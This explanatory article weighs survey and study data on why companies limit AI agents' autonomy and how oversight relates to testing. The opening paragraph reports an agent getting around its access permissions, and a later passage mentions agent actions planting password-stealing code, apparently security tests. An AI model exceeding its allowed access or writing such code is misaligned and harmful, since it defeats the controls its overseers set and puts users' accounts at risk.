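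Permissions can limit an agent even when the team trusts its answers. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could still get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. A higher score on refund requests would not fix that problem.

In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 52% of respondents named security, privacy and compliance as an obstacle to more autonomous agents, and 51% named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale. Deciding when an agent should need approval was difficult for 45%, and 42% lacked a live view of what agents were doing. Dynatrace concludes that companies are struggling with control, a problem its products address. The answers support all of the explanations except perhaps capability, which isn't among these four obstacles.

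Anthropic's data allows a rough test of whether people supervise agents mainly to prevent irreversible harm. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample appeared irreversible, yet a person seemed to be involved in up to 73%. Either people supervise far more than the risk of permanent damage requires, or they also care about reversible mistakes. The second is certainly true to some extent. Reversing a wrong refund, for example, still takes a clerk's time and frustrates the customer.

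Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while those that sent meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups scored high on both, as the stakes explanation predicts. Some of the exceptions, such as agents planting code to steal passwords, were probably security tests rather than real work. The scores are a model's estimates based on isolated actions, so they are better for comparing groups than as absolute measures of risk or autonomy.

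The study also found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If people supervised agents according to how likely the agents were to fail, they should be more involved in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. Convenience may therefore determine how much autonomy agents get as much as evidence of their reliability does.

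### Failures after passing the tests

VentureBeat has asked companies about testing and autonomy in monthly surveys, which give the most recent evidence on how the two relate:

| 2026 | Respondents | Saw a failure reach customers after the agent passed tests | Allow unreviewed changes or plan to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 157 | half | two thirds |
| July | 108 | 49% | 75% |
| August | 140 | 61% | 56% |

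The August failure figure covers organizations that test before release. The July and August figures for unreviewed changes cover organizations that run autonomous agents. Small differences between months therefore mean little.

The 61% figure is weak evidence that evaluation is poor, because respondents had only to recall one failure in the past 12 months, by an agent or another language model feature. If the refund agent handled 10,000 requests a week and failed on one in 10,000, about 52 failures would reach customers in a year. A company with excellent tests and a busy agent would still answer yes. We can infer from the figure that passing tests doesn't guarantee safety, but little about how often agents fail or whether better tests would have caught the problem.

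From July to August, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 75% to 56%, while the share using OpenAI's evaluation tool rose from 31% to 59%. If a lack of tools were holding autonomy back, wider use of them should have increased it. Plumb suggests that companies are glad to use automated tests but don't want to rely on them alone. That explanation is reasonable and also fits the complaint that evaluations don't match real outcomes, since a better tool doesn't supply the missing answers.

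Such a large change in one month is doubtful. The surveys reached separate groups of people who chose to take part, and 53% of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among these decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%, so the difference in purchasing authority doesn't explain it, but other differences between the groups might. Companies rarely adopt software fast enough for one product's share to nearly double in a month, so the rise in tool use suggests that the August respondents worked at different kinds of companies.

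In the July survey, companies whose agents had failed after passing tests were moving faster than others to remove human review, according to Renascence, a consultancy's news page. This is odd, because such a failure should slow companies down if they set autonomy according to the evidence. The most likely explanation is that companies with many agents have more failures and are also more committed to automation. Some may also have fixed the fault and regained their confidence. Trust in automated evaluation rose from 5% in June to 13% in July, though again among different respondents.

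### Keeping people involved on purpose

Pan and colleagues doubt that teams would raise autonomy if they could. They argue that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle even after agents improve, because many agents exist to help an expert who remains responsible for the work. For example, a nurse who uses the insurance agent still has to understand the request and take responsibility for it.

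OpenAI's researchers seem to value coding agents even when the agents need help. EconoTimes reported that, in answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, although those agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone. A team can get most of what it wants from an agent while still supervising it.

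Business surveys somewhat support this view. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) has a chapter titled "Human oversight is intentional and enduring". In Deloitte's August survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 75% of leaders agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation alone. But 61% of the same leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. These answers are consistent only if working with agents can include supervising them from a distance.

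The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Someone who spends 20 minutes agreeing on a plan and then lets the agent take 40 steps may have more control than someone who clicks "approve" 40 times, but counting steps or approvals would make the second agent look more closely supervised.

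It is hard to know how much of this is a free choice. A team that can't measure its agent's failure rate has to keep a reviewer, and may come to describe the reviewer as part of the design. If the retailer had solid evidence that the agent made fewer mistakes than the clerk, and still kept the clerk because customers like to know that a person is involved or because somebody has to be accountable, that would be a design choice. In some fields, teams have no choice. As Dhanorkar and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk systems, however well those systems perform.

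### Which way does the cause run?

None of these studies varied how well teams evaluated their agents and measured the effect on autonomy. They compare teams, tasks or months that differ in many ways. A rich company can afford better models, better tests and better security, so its agents may have more autonomy without any one of these being the reason.

Low autonomy can also cause weak evaluation. If a clerk checks every refund an agent proposes before the retailer pays it, the retailer may never build a test set because it seems like an unnecessary expense. A researcher surveying the retailer would find weak evaluation and a closely supervised agent, and might conclude that the weak evaluation led to the supervision. For the seven interviewed teams that lacked test coverage, weak evaluation could be either a cause or a result of low autonomy.

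The samples leave out some cases. Pan and colleagues' main results exclude agents that companies withdrew, some of which may have had too much autonomy. Anthropic has data only on its own customers and can't tell whether someone reviews an agent's work after the last tool call. VentureBeat's respondents are people who read about AI agents and choose to answer questions about them.

Between the 2025 interviews and the surveys of late 2026, models became much more capable, evaluation tools spread, and people gained a year of experience with agents. Any of these changes could explain an increase in autonomy over that period. Comparing a 2025 step count with a 2026 answer about unreviewed changes also wouldn't show how large the increase was.
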